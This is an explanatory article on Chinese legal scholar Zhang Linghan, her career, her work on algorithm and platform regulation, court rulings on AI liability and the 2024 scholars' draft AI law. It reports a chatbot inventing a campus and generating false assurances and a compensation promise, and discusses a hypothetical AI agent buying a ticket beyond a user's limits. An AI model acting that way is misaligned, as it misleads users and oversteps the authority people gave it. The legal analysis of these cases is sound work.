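# Zhang Linghan: Career, Research and Advisory Work in AI Law

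## Who is Zhang Linghan, and how did a civil-law scholar come to work on AI?

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) is a Chinese legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing who works on the regulation of algorithms, online platforms and artificial intelligence. In 2024 she led the academics who wrote a full draft of an AI law for China, and she was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI. China was the first country to introduce binding rules on AI, and TIME, in *Zhang Linghan* (2024), attributed much of that progress to her influence. The extent of her influence is hard to verify because Chinese rules name agencies but not the experts who advised them.

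### From civil law to algorithms

Zhang began in civil law, here meaning private law, which covers contracts, property, family, and compensation for harm. She took her bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at the law school of Jilin University, in northeast China. The China University of Political Science and Law (2022) staff page lists these degrees and a stay as a visiting scholar at Cornell University in the United States, but gives no years for any of them. The page still puts civil and commercial law first among her research interests. It also lists her as a council member of the national family law society, a role that is unusual for an AI specialist but fits her civil-law background.

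The book *Research on Tort Liability of Online Virtual Property*, for which China University of Political Science and Law also gives no year, links the two halves of Zhang's career. Tort law determines when one person must compensate another for a harm, whether or not they have a contract. Online virtual property means things of value that exist only as records in a computer system. *网络虚拟财产的离婚分割* (李, 2025), a paper on dividing such property in a divorce, lists game equipment, short-video accounts, online shops and virtual currency as typical examples.

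Chinese courts were hearing disputes over virtual property long before the legislature addressed it. 康 (2021), in *数字经济下虚拟财产的立法进路*, a paper on how China should legislate on the subject, dates the first case to 2003, when Li Hongchen sued the online-game company Arctic Ice. Later disputes have involved theft, fraudulent trades and wrongs by the operators. The Civil Code of 2020 covers the subject in one sentence. Article 127 provides that where other laws protect data and online virtual property, those laws apply. 李 takes this as formal recognition, even though the article only refers to other laws. 康 agrees that it settled whether virtual items count as property, and adds that scholars still dispute what kind of property they are and who owns them.

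The dispute affects whom a player can sue for compensation. Suppose a player's rare sword disappears from a game. If the sword is the player's property in the full sense, the player can sue whoever took it. If the player has only a contractual claim against the operator, the operator is the natural defendant, and the thief, who has no contract with the player, is much harder to sue. 康 proposes that there are two contracts, one for the service and one for safekeeping, because whatever the player buys or earns is kept on the operator's servers, like a coat in a cloakroom. A tort scholar starts instead from the loss and asks who caused it, who was careless and what it was worth.

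Either way, the argument soon involves the operator, the company that runs the server and keeps the logs. It can delete the account, and it often holds the only evidence of what happened. Studying tort liability for virtual property therefore means studying, at least in part, what a platform owes its users.

This leads naturally to algorithms, because large platforms automate most of their decisions. The online shop in the list above, for example, gets much of its value from where the marketplace ranks it in search results. A change in the ranking can ruin the shop even if nobody steals anything, and the owner would have to work out who was at fault and prove it when the ranking system is secret. Algorithm regulation deals with such problems by placing legal duties on those who use automated systems to rank, recommend, price or decide.

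This path is an inference from the subjects Zhang chose, and she may remember it differently. It fits one firm date, 2019, when a law journal published *算法权力的兴起、异化及法律规制*, her article on the rise of "algorithmic power" and how law should respond. The date comes from a footnote in *算法透明层次论* (2023), a paper on algorithmic transparency. The article came two years before Chinese regulators published their first draft rules on recommendation algorithms. CUPL calls her one of the pioneers of the subject in China, which the date makes believable, though a university's praise for its own professor is weak evidence. Her other listed book, which won a prize, is about governing algorithms.

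Zhang still approaches AI partly as a civil lawyer. In July 2026 the news site The Paper asked her about a man who had sued over false information from an AI tool. In her answer, carried by the web portal NetEase (网易) in *法学何为｜张凌寒：法律如何回应人工智能时代的责任追问？* (2026), she went straight to damages. She said that non-material losses are hard to calculate, and that courts often dismiss such claims on the ground that the person suffered no substantial harm. This is the same problem as with the missing sword, but the loss is even less tangible.

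Zhang's *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), on what kind of AI law China needs, proposes a statute in the style of "general provisions", which would set out basic principles and leave the details for later. The Civil Code also opens with a book of general provisions, which includes Article 127.

### The posts at CUPL

CUPL's staff page does not list the year Zhang moved there or any of her earlier employers. The page is dated 25 June 2022, so she had most likely arrived by then, although CUPL has since added entries from 2024.

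Zhang was a professor at China University of Political Science and Law's Institute of Data Law (数据法治研究院). She listed the institute as her affiliation on the 2024 paper about the AI law. She listed both the institute and the UN body on *算法技术的法律规制* (2024), a paper on regulating algorithms that she wrote with Chen Zengbao of the Hangzhou Internet Court.

English translations of Zhang's titles vary, which can make one job look like several or a position sound more senior than it is, so it helps to check the Chinese. In *Zhang Linghan*, the Brussels think tank CERRE uses CUPL's translation, but Tsinghua University's speaker page, *ZHANG Linghan*, gives the institute's name as the "Institute of Data Law and Governance". The Tsinghua page also lists her as "Director" of the China Law Society's internet and information law society, while CUPL's Chinese text lists her as 理事, a member of the council.

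That advice also settles her present post. *AI and Democracy*, Peking University Law School's account of a lecture that the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig gave in Beijing on 8 July 2025, still places Zhang at the data-law institute, but gives the institute yet another English name. By 6 February 2026, the China Daily report *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) was calling her dean of CUPL's "School of Artificial Intelligence and Law". The Paper introduced her in July 2026 as 院长 of the 人工智能法研究院.

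The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same body. A 研究院 is a research institute, while a teaching school would normally be a 学院. The head of either is a 院长, which is probably why the institute was translated as a school and its head as a dean. So Zhang now heads CUPL's institute of AI law, and if Peking University's description was up to date, she took the post between July 2025 and February 2026.

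It is unclear when the institute was founded, or whether it replaced the Institute of Data Law or exists alongside it. CUPL has had a similarly named body for much longer. Its College of Comparative Law set up a Research Centre for AI Law in 2018, drawing scholars from several of the university's law schools, according to China University of Political Science and Law's *Centre for AI Legal Studies of CUPL* (2022). Their shared subject does not prove that the institute grew out of the centre.

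### How China makes rules on AI

In China, laws, which the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee passes, rank below only the constitution. Regulations from the State Council, the country's cabinet, rank next, followed by departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue alone or jointly. Departmental rules are binding, and a company that ignores them can face serious consequences. But China's Legislation Law does not let a ministry cut people's rights or add to their duties unless a law or a State Council measure gives it a basis. A regulator who wants to do something new about AI may therefore need the legislature or the State Council to act first.

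China has no comprehensive AI law, so the help has so far come from laws on neighbouring subjects. *Legal Landscapes*, a guide by Wang, Zhu and other partners of the law firm Shihui, describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for one technology or one use and rely on existing cybersecurity and data protection laws for the rest. Three departmental rules matter most for Zhang's work. The dates of the first two are in Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and the date of the third is in *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), a report by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (金杜律师事务所).

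- **Recommendation algorithms** (in force 1 March 2022): users may switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use algorithms for unreasonable price discrimination or to deny gig workers fair pay and rest.
- **Deep synthesis**, meaning media that AI has made or altered (in force 10 January 2023): providers must mark such content, and must remind users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice.
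- **Generative AI services** (in force 15 August 2023): these "interim measures" set compliance duties for services such as chatbots, and were China's first rules specifically for generative AI.

The first of these also created algorithm filing, which requires certain online services to register their algorithms with the cyberspace regulator. It applies to algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people.

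Sheehan broke the finished texts of the first two rules into their separate terms and requirements, and traced each one back to where it had first come up. He found that Xi Jinping and other Communist Party leaders set the general direction, but much of the content came from mid-level officials, academics, journalists and technology companies, not from the top as outsiders often imagine. The party was originally worried about control of online content, because news apps were choosing stories by algorithm and it could no longer be sure which ones people saw.

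In 2020 a magazine article, drawing on research by Chinese sociologists of labour, described how delivery apps endangered riders through the routes and delivery times their algorithms set. It caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had written protections for such workers into the rules on recommendation algorithms. Companies also influenced regulators, persuading them to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis".

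Scholars can take part in this process by publishing, sitting on ministries' expert committees, or commenting on drafts, publicly or privately. Zhang has done committee work for the industry and public security ministries, which both co-signed the two early rules. That work does not show that Zhang shaped any particular clause. Sheehan's method does not show this either, because it is good at tracing where an idea came from but much worse at dividing credit among the people who held it. Sheehan also does not claim that academic debate decides policy, only that it gives officials material to choose from.

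The most ambitious proposal a Chinese academic can offer is a scholars' draft, the full text of a proposed law with no official standing. The practice is familiar from Zhang's old field, civil law, where teams under Liang Huixing and Wang Liming each published a complete draft civil code years before the legislature adopted one. A scholars' draft has to be more specific than a journal article, which can call for "appropriate oversight" without saying what that means. It has to name the regulator, define who is covered and set the penalty, so readers can see what its drafters would actually do.

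Scholars wrote the draft of a comprehensive AI law that was in circulation by March 2024, and no state body had proposed it. TIME named Zhang as its first listed author but wrote that China had "circulated a preliminary draft", wording that makes it easy to mistake the text for a government bill.

A rival text, the second version of a "model law" on AI, was also circulating that year. The editors of a Beijing journal brought together scholars from several institutions, including Zhang, to discuss the question in 杨, 张 and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024). In their introduction, the editors credit the drafts with helping to make support for an AI law the mainstream position among Chinese academics, but concede that there was still considerable dispute about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

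Academics are still producing new drafts of an AI law. In October 2026 four research bodies, including Zhejiang University's law school, published an "expert draft" labelled version 1.0. Scholars interviewed for *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), an article in the business magazine Caixin, said the draft protects users' rights through specific provisions. They said it also addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures to clear in advance and heavy burdens on small firms.

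## What has Zhang argued about algorithms, platforms and liability?

Zhang's work on algorithms starts from the idea that algorithms give their operators power. The title of her 2019 article also refers to the "alienation" of this power (异化, a term for a thing turning against the people it ought to serve). Her book *Governing Power: Regulation of Algorithms in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which shares the theme, won the Ninth Dong Biwu Youth Law Achievement Award. China University of Political Science and Law says her work has been cited more than a thousand times.

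Contract law mostly assumes that two parties can bargain, or at least walk away. But a ride-hailing company that assigns trips and sets pay by algorithm does not bargain with each driver, and a driver who walks away loses an income. If lawyers treat the company as holding power, they can borrow the limits that public law puts on officials, such as a duty to publish the rules and hear complaints. Zhang reasoned this way in her July 2026 interview with The Paper, where she said that opaque technology had partly replaced due process in the management of workers.

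The concept of algorithmic power has critics. Hao (2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制*, a study of how governments use algorithms to make decisions, argues that scholars who build on the concept have not produced a rigorous theory of regulation, partly because they disagree about what the term means. Some of them hold that the algorithm itself is the power, which makes it unclear whom the law should restrain, since a court can give orders to a company but not to code. Zhou and Huang (2026), in *数字权力的"第三领域"属性*, argue that the usual division between the private digital power of platforms and the public digital power of the state explains too little, and they place digital power in a separate "third sphere". Zhang's concrete proposals can hold up regardless of this dispute, because most of them name a company, regulator or court that must act.

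A more practical objection is about when regulators should act. They can set conditions before an algorithm causes trouble, for instance by making companies disclose how it works, or they can hold someone to account afterwards. Shen Weiwei, then an associate professor at CUPL, argued in *算法透明原则的迷思* that transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and that the law should give it only a supporting role behind accountability after the fact.

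In their 2024 paper on regulating algorithms, Zhang and Chen still aimed for transparent and explainable rules, but they also wanted regulation to vary with the setting in which a company uses an algorithm. This answers part of Shen's objection. A delivery company can tell riders how it calculates a late penalty without publishing its code, even if disclosure would be useless in another setting.

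### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

Chen's court, the Hangzhou Internet Court, later decided the case that opened The Paper's interview with Zhang. The claimant, whom reports identify only as Liang, began using a chatbot app in March 2025. That June he asked it about a vocational college in Yunnan, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the app generated assurances that the campus was real and a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions information from the college's website, the app generated an admission of error and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

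He did so on 25 July, according to *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper. He asked for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the app had misled him and that the company owed him the compensation it had promised.

Song and Wu (2026) report the court's reasoning in *全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉*, written for the People's Court Daily. The judges considered the promise first. They reasoned that an AI system is not a person in civil law, so it cannot make a binding declaration or act as someone's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to express its own intention, and had never indicated that it would stand behind whatever the model generated. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

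The court next considered whether Liang had to prove fault. Manufacturers can be liable for defective products even if they were careful, but the court classed the chatbot as a service. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose to check its quality against, that its text is not usually highly dangerous, and that the company cannot adequately foresee or control each answer. The judges also worried that liability without fault would hold back the industry.

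Under the fault rule, the court asked what a careful provider would have done. It set strict duties to screen out illegal content, and duties to warn users prominently that answers may be wrong and to use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the ruling for the same report, explained that a provider is at fault simply for outputting prohibited content, but only has to make a reasonable effort to ensure ordinary accuracy. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which the system looks up documents before it answers.

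Liang said he had missed his chance to apply to the college and had spent money checking the information and enforcing his rights, but he offered no valid evidence of either loss. The court also found that the false answer had not substantially affected his decision about where to apply. His claim therefore failed on fault, damage and causation, and succeeding on only one of these would not have won him the case.

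This was a first-instance judgment from December 2025, although The Paper's introduction to the interview called it a final-instance one. It took effect because neither side appealed, as lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons noted in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). No higher court has therefore reviewed its reasoning. The lawyers also pointed out that the judges expected more of services in sensitive fields such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship, and that the case left open what happens when a false answer harms a child or a mentally vulnerable user.

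### Making fault the general rule

On 7 September 2026, less than six weeks after Zhang's interview appeared, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. The court had no AI law to apply, so it based the opinion on existing statutes, as it explained in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). It left some questions open, including whether copyright protects AI output and when developers may train on copyrighted work, because it saw no consensus on them. Zhao also noted these two gaps in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

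Article 3 makes fault the default basis for liability. Judges should depart from it only where a statute expressly imposes liability without fault, or presumes fault and leaves the defendant to disprove it. They should judge fault by how the defendant used the system, how autonomous and transparent it was, how much harm it could do and whether anyone could technically have prevented the harm. Sun (2026), in *规则转译*, a commentary for Legal Daily, welcomed the way the court separated physical products from generative AI. A self-driving car can injure people directly, so the stricter law of product liability applies to its defects, whereas a chatbot mostly outputs information.

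The court also adapted a rule from internet law to generative AI. If a chatbot produces text that damages someone's reputation or privacy, that person can notify the provider, which becomes liable if it fails to act in time. Si Yanli, of the court's research office, defended the rule at the launch. According to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026), Si said that providers cannot review every result or foresee what users will type, but can act once they know of a problem.

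Providers sometimes lose such cases. *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the People's Court Daily's account of how the opinion came about, mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge. The outcome may have differed because Chinese law protects reputation as a right in itself, whereas Liang complained only of lost money and a lost opportunity.

### What counts as harm?

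Zhang proposes to address cases like Liang's by changing what the law recognises as damage. In the interview with The Paper she defined data-information harm (数据信息损害) as non-material harm from the unlawful collection or misuse of personal data, from algorithmic discrimination or from false generated information. She accepted that existing law provides a basic framework for compensation, but said that courts struggle with harm that is scattered across many people, builds up slowly or consists only of an increased risk.

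Suppose a company leaks the phone numbers of a million customers. Most of the customers will never lose money to fraud, and those who do may be unable to trace it to the leak. Even if a judge valued each person's lost privacy at 50 yuan, hardly anyone would sue for that amount, although the total would be 50 million yuan.

Zhang wants the legislature to list the common types of data-information harm, so that claimants no longer have to persuade each judge that the category exists. She also suggests that courts explore standard or fixed compensation for each type. For small harms that affect many people, such as the phone-number leak, she would use public-interest litigation, in which a prosecutor or an authorised organisation sues on behalf of the public.

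It would have done much less for Liang. A fixed sum would have spared him from proving the size of his loss, and a recognised category might have helped him show that he had suffered one. He would still have lost on fault, because the company had warned its users and taken the usual technical precautions. The legislature would also have to decide which false answers count as harm. Liang spotted the mistake, checked it against the college's website and argued with a chatbot about it. If the law entitled him to a fixed payment for that, it might also entitle other users to payments for millions of wrong answers every day.

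In China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), Shen Weixing, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for AI and law, said that requiring fault prevents courts from imposing liability indiscriminately and discouraging innovation. This is an argument against strict liability, which Zhang did not ask for in the interview. Her proposal concerns what a victim can recover, so a court could adopt it and still require fault.

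Part of her category already falls outside the default, because China's Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault when a company's handling of personal data causes damage. The company then has to show that it was careful. A victim of the phone-number leak therefore starts in a stronger position than Liang did, but still lacks a way to put a value on the harm, which is the gap Zhang identifies.

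### Supervising the algorithm that manages workers

The Paper asked Zhang about algorithms that fine delivery riders and force ride-hailing drivers to accept trips. Chinese policy already calls on platforms to disclose the rules that directly affect workers, including those on order assignment, pay, working time, rewards and penalties. Zhang wants regulators to go further and prioritize supervising dispatch algorithms. Under Zhang's proposal, independent testers would check the algorithms for discrimination and invasions of privacy, and no algorithmic rule could override workers' rights to rest, pay and fair employment.

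She also wants workers to be able to appeal to regulators and the courts. The agencies responsible for labour, the internet, transport and market regulation would supervise platforms jointly. In court, a rider might challenge a fine for arriving late when the app had planned a route through a gate that closes at night. The rider cannot prove this without the company's routing records, so Zhang would have the judge order the company to produce them, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refused, the judge would apply the rules on obstruction of evidence, which let a court accept the other side's version of what the missing records contain. The judge would then consider whether the penalty rule was lawful and whether the company had applied it reasonably that night.

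This last step is the most useful part of the proposal. A rule that fines riders for lateness may be lawful in general and still produce an absurd result when a locked gate delays a rider. Testing before launch would probably miss that. Shen Weiwei's preference for accountability after the fact also looks strongest here, since a company can change its dispatch system the week after it passes a test.

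Tian (2022), in *技术从属性下雇主的算法权力与法律规制*, approached the same problem through labour law. Lawyers usually identify an employment relationship by the worker's personal, economic or organisational subordination to the employer. Tian added technical subordination, in which the employer controls the worker through machines and software, and treated the algorithm as an extension of the employer's power to manage. On this view, an algorithm should not directly decide matters of major importance to workers or undermine their solidarity. Zhang's proposals are milder in one respect, because she would let the algorithm decide and then allow a challenge. They may also reach further, because a regulator can inspect a dispatch system without first settling whether the riders are employees, which platforms often dispute.

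The Supreme People's Court did less here. Its summary of the opinion's articles on civil wrongs mentions consumers, personal data and personality rights, but not workers. For road accidents, the court did adopt something close to Zhang's evidence proposal. An (2026) reported in *读懂最高法新规*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, that judges may require carmakers, sellers and operators to hand over complete driving records when the court needs them to establish the cause of a crash. The crash victim has much the same problem as the rider at the locked gate, because the other side holds the data.

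### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

An AI agent plans and carries out tasks with tools, so its mistakes can cost money before anyone reads its output. In such cases, Zhang first asks whether the act fell within a human authorisation that was real, clear and continuing. She argues that a single blanket consent at sign-up is not enough, because permission should depend on the setting, the type of act and the risk. If the agent stayed within valid authority, and a law or contract covers the situation, the legal effects of its act can fall on the user.

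Zhang would separately divide compensation for any damage among the developer, the provider, the deployer and the user, according to how much control each had, whether each breached a duty of care, who benefited from the risk and how much each contributed to the loss. If the agent exceeded its authority, she would also ask whether the companies had built in limits that block risky acts, a second confirmation for important ones, and a way for a person to step in.

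Suppose a user tells an agent to book a refundable flight for less than 1,500 yuan, and the agent buys a non-refundable one for 1,900 yuan. The authorisation was real, because the user did want a flight, and it was clear, but the purchase broke both conditions. Under Zhang's test, the agent acted outside its authority. A box the user ticked months earlier, allowing the agent to "complete purchases", should not change that conclusion.

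The airline, however, received a valid order and payment and does not know about the 1,500-yuan limit. If a human assistant had made the booking, the airline might have relied on the rule that protects those who reasonably believe an agent has authority. That rule is awkward to apply here because the Hangzhou court held that an AI system cannot be a legal agent. But the court also asked whether the company had used its model as a tool to express its own intention, and someone who tells software to buy a ticket seems to be doing just that. A judge could therefore hold the user to the purchase. Zhang's test concerns the permission between the user and the agent, and does not settle what a third party may assume.

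The loss is easier to deal with, at least at first. If the user takes the flight anyway, the overpayment is 400 yuan. If the user's plans change, the whole 1,900 yuan may be gone. The company that deployed the agent could have compared the price with the limit before paying and asked the user to confirm. If it did neither, control and duty of care are both reasons to hold it responsible, and so is benefit if it earned a commission on the sale. If it did ask and the user tapped "confirm" without reading, much of the blame moves to the user. If the airline's website wrongly labelled the fare as refundable, the airline caused part of the loss, although it is not one of the four parties on Zhang's list.

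Smaller changes to the facts can also make the authorisation unclear, so that the first step of the test gives no firm answer. It is uncertain, for example, whether the agent broke the limit if a booking fee raised the fare from 1,480 yuan to 1,530, or whether a ticket counts as refundable if the refund carries a 60 per cent charge. The second step is uncertain too, because Zhang gave no weights for the four factors. A developer with a great deal of control and no commission might owe more or less than a deployer with little control and a commission.

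The Supreme People's Court listed no separate rule for AI agents in its summary of the articles on civil wrongs, so for now a judge would start by considering fault. Several of the court's factors, such as a system's autonomy and whether anyone could have prevented the harm, overlap with Zhang's. The nearest specific rule concerns driver assistance. China Daily quoted Shen Weixing as saying that the driver, manufacturer and seller will share liability for an accident, but An described a narrower rule that applies when a defect in the car and a driver's mistake combine to cause the same damage. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each party then pays for its own share, or an equal share if the court cannot determine the shares.

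Zhang's factors don't give a result for the ticket, but if a judge applied Article 1172 and found both the developer and the deployer at fault, each might owe 200 yuan of the 400-yuan overpayment.

### Personal data and older users

Agents also need access to their users' accounts, messages and devices, which makes it harder for people to know what they have agreed to share. Zhang told The Paper that such systems collect data less visibly and across more platforms than earlier services did. She would keep the existing principles, which require companies to collect only the data they need, use it for a stated purpose and keep it secure. But she would adjust how the law defines personal information, how people exercise their rights and who bears responsibility. She did not say what those adjustments should be, so her answer gives little help to the person the interviewer asked about, who discovers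 that a company has used their data for AI training without their consent.

The Supreme People's Court was more specific. Developers may generally train on personal data that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly refused, as the People's Court Daily explained in *以人为本智能向善* (2026). However, they need consent if the use would have a major effect on the person. To decide what is reasonable, judges should consider whether the model needs the data, how sensitive it is and what use the person could have expected when making it public. This rule favours developers, since people can't refuse a use they don't know about, and few know which models have used their data.

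Zhang's concern for older people is access. She said that technology should adapt to people, and called for simple modes, voice controls and a human alternative when public services and courts use AI. A pensioner who cannot get through an automated benefits form could then speak to an official. She also proposed involving guardians or relatives when an AI system handles matters that seriously affect an older person's interests. This proposal needs more care than the others, because many older people who struggle with an app can manage their own affairs, and some have good reason to keep their relatives out of them.

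## What part has Zhang played in drafting China's AI rules?

Zhang's proposals bind nobody until a legislature, ministry or court adopts them, but she has several official channels for putting them forward. The staff page of China University of Political Science and Law lists the following domestic posts, without dates:

- expert member of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's communications science and technology committee
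- member of the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity legal advisory committee
- member of a "National Group of AI Ethics and Guidelines"
- expert member of the China Information Security Law Committee
- council member of the China Law Society's internet and information law society, and of the national family law society

The ethics group appears only in the English half of the page, which makes it hard to match to a Chinese body.

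All of these posts are advisory or scholarly, so Zhang can comment on rules, sometimes early, but cannot adopt or block them. How much influence an adviser has depends on the officials running the process. Sheehan found that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator behind the early AI rules, may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some only have an informal chat, while others write commissioned reports or draft parts of the text. The draft then goes to the regulator's own bureaus, other ministries, the public and the ministries again, and a clause written by an adviser can be removed at any of these stages.

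Neither of Zhang's ministry committees belongs to the internet regulator, but the regulator often uses experts with ties to other ministries. CUPL says Zhang took part in "legislative advisory work" on algorithms, platforms, data security and AI, but does not name any law or rule.

### The 2024 scholars' draft

The draft AI law is much easier to assess, because its full text is public and its authors are named. Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) appeared on 16 March on the WeChat account of a research institute at East China University of Political Science and Law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it into English that May.

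Zhang led a group of seven. Five of the others also work at universities: Yang Jianjun, Zhao Jingwu, Han Xuzhi, Zheng Zhifeng and Xu Xiaoben. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. According to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), the think tank's staff have worked closely with the internet regulator on AI.

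The text has 96 articles in nine chapters. The longest chapter, with 18 articles, is about promoting the industry. Others cover general principles, users' rights, the duties of developers and providers, supervision, rules for particular uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, international cooperation, legal liability and definitions.

Every developer and provider would have to assess a product's risks before launch, including possible bias, and keep the report for at least three years. A stricter set of duties covers "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as:

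- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom, dignity or similar interests
- foundation models (general models on which others build products) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use
- anything else that laws or State Council regulations add

If regulators decide that a hospital's diagnostic system is critical, its provider has seven working days from the notice to register on a national platform. The provider must set up a dedicated security unit and publish the contact details of the person in charge. At least once a year, it must assess the system's risks, fix what it finds and report to the regulator. It must also warn users of risks, give them a practical way to supervise the system, and keep an emergency plan. Regulators can carry out random inspections and, when necessary, bring in outside auditors.

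Under the definition, a foundation model becomes critical at "a certain level", but the draft gives no number. This lets regulators set the number and raise it as models grow, but a company reading the draft could not tell whether the heaviest duties would apply to it.

The draft would support industry with public computing power for smaller firms, shared public data, research funding, tax credits and priority in government purchasing. Companies could also test products in a supervised pilot scheme with some relief from liability. Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to mark the source conspicuously, which would be difficult when a model is trained on billions of web pages. Article 36 would allow copyright in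 AI-generated work that meets the usual legal conditions, depending on how much the user contributed. The Supreme People's Court left these two copyright questions open in September 2026.

Article 95, which excludes "free and open-source AI" from the law altogether, is the draft's most generous provision and probably its weakest. It makes sense to protect volunteers who publish code, since they cannot run a security unit. But the exclusion has no size limit, so a large company could apparently avoid every duty for critical AI by releasing its most powerful model free under an open licence. The draft also does not define "open-source". Article 90 adds to the confusion by separately exempting open-source foundation models from joint liability for what others do with them, which would hardly be necessary if the law did not apply to them at all. A company that builds a paid product on an open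 model would still be liable for its own product.

The draft's liability rules come closest to Zhang's other work. For ordinary AI, a provider must pay for damage if it failed to meet its duties under the law, so a provider that skips the risk assessment could be sued as well as fined. For critical AI, the provider is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. A provider that is told about a user's wrongdoing and does nothing shares liability for the further damage. Prosecutors and consumer organisations could sue on behalf of large groups, which Zhang still recommends for small, widespread harms. However, the draft does not include her category of data-information harm.

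These rules might have changed how the court approached Liang's case, in which a chatbot invented a college campus. If the model had been large enough to count as critical, the company would have had to prove that it had been careful. It probably could have done so by pointing to its warnings and its retrieval system, and Liang still had no valid evidence of a loss.

The maximum fine for a serious violation is 50 million yuan or five per cent of the previous year's turnover. Managers could be fined up to one million yuan and temporarily barred from senior posts. A company that runs an effective compliance system and cooperates could have its penalty reduced or waived, and Article 93 extends this to criminal penalties.

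Article 37 would stop employers from punishing or dismissing workers solely because of an AI system's decision. This is firmer than what Zhang told The Paper in 2026, when she emphasised inspection and appeal. But the provision refers to employers and labour contracts, so it might not help delivery riders who lack employee status.

### The rival drafts

The main alternative draft came earlier, in August 2023, when a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui published version 1.0 of a model AI law. Its central tool is a "negative list" of AI activities that no one could develop or release without a government permit, as the Concordia AI researcher Jason Zhou explained in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). Version 3.0 keeps a licensing system based on such a list, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*.

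Under Zhang's draft, a company needs a licence only where another law or regulation requires one. For critical AI, it must register and report. The difference would matter most to a start-up with a new kind of model, which might wait months for a licence but could launch after its own assessment if it only had to register. Licensing gives regulators a chance to stop a dangerous product before it reaches anyone, whereas registration mostly helps them find products to investigate after release.

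The two drafts also differ on foundation models. The model law would require a yearly "social responsibility report" on them from an independent body made up mainly of outsiders. Zhang's draft lets the developer of a critical system carry out the yearly assessment itself or hire someone to do it. Regulators could still inspect, but the yearly assessment would be less independent.

Wayne Wei Wang, Lingfeng Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the model law centralised and precautionary, and the 2024 draft flexible and tiered. The contrast fits the provisions on who regulates AI, since Zhang's group would leave each ministry in charge of AI in its own field, under a national coordinating mechanism. But both drafts are too vague in places. Jason Zhou noted that the model law did not specify how regulators would draw up the negative list, and Zhang's draft does not specify how large a model must be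 to count as critical.

Zhejiang University's draft came in October 2026, after two and a half more years of disputes. Caixin introduced it with three questions: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, where a provider's liability ends when its model gives a wrong answer, and how the victim of a face-swap video can gather evidence and defend their rights. Zhang's draft has rules for the first two. On the third, it would require providers to block or delete maliciously used biometric material on request, but it does not help the victim gather evidence. Zhang's draft would also require a risk assessment before launch even for a harmless product, the kind of step companies were complaining about by 2026.

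People on both sides of the rivalry have also worked together. Six of the seven drafters joined Zhou Hui in the 2024 journal discussion of why China needed an AI law. Zhang and Zhou also co-authored "China's Emerging Regulation Towards an Open Future for AI", which appeared in *Science* on 9 October 2025. Zhang Linghan is listed ninth of ten authors and Zhou last in the publication list on Tongji University's staff page, *Prof. ZHANG Taolue* (2020, since updated).

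The first author, Zhu Yue of Tongji University, presented China's framework as a possible blueprint for other countries, according to the university's news page. One pillar the article describes is the gradual release of AI products, from closed tests to real-world use, as with road trials of driverless cars. The pilot scheme in the 2024 draft follows a similar idea. The article shows that the leaders of two competing drafts could agree on a public account of Chinese regulation, but the author list does not show which parts Zhang wrote.

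### How far can Zhang's influence be traced?

As evidence of Zhang's influence, TIME cited her position as first author of the draft, her seats on the two ministry committees and her part in consultations on many laws. These show that she took part and that officials thought her worth consulting, but they don't connect her to a particular clause. The draft cannot have influenced the three main departmental rules, because they were all in force before it appeared.

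Sheehan looked for such connections in the first two rules, those on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. The evidence behind them varies a good deal:

| Provision | Where Sheehan traces it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for workers managed by algorithm | A 2020 magazine exposé that drew on Sun Ping and other sociologists | Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the spark |
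| The term "deep synthesis" | A May 2020 report by Tencent's research institute | Inference: state media had never used the term before, but how it reached the drafters is unknown |
| Algorithm filing | The legal scholar Liu Deliang, who called for it in 2016, or New York City's directory of algorithms | Inference: Liu's appears to be the earliest public call, and an expert mentioned New York during the consultations |
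| Ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices | The market regulator | Inference: the ban was missing from the draft and appeared once this regulator had co-signed |

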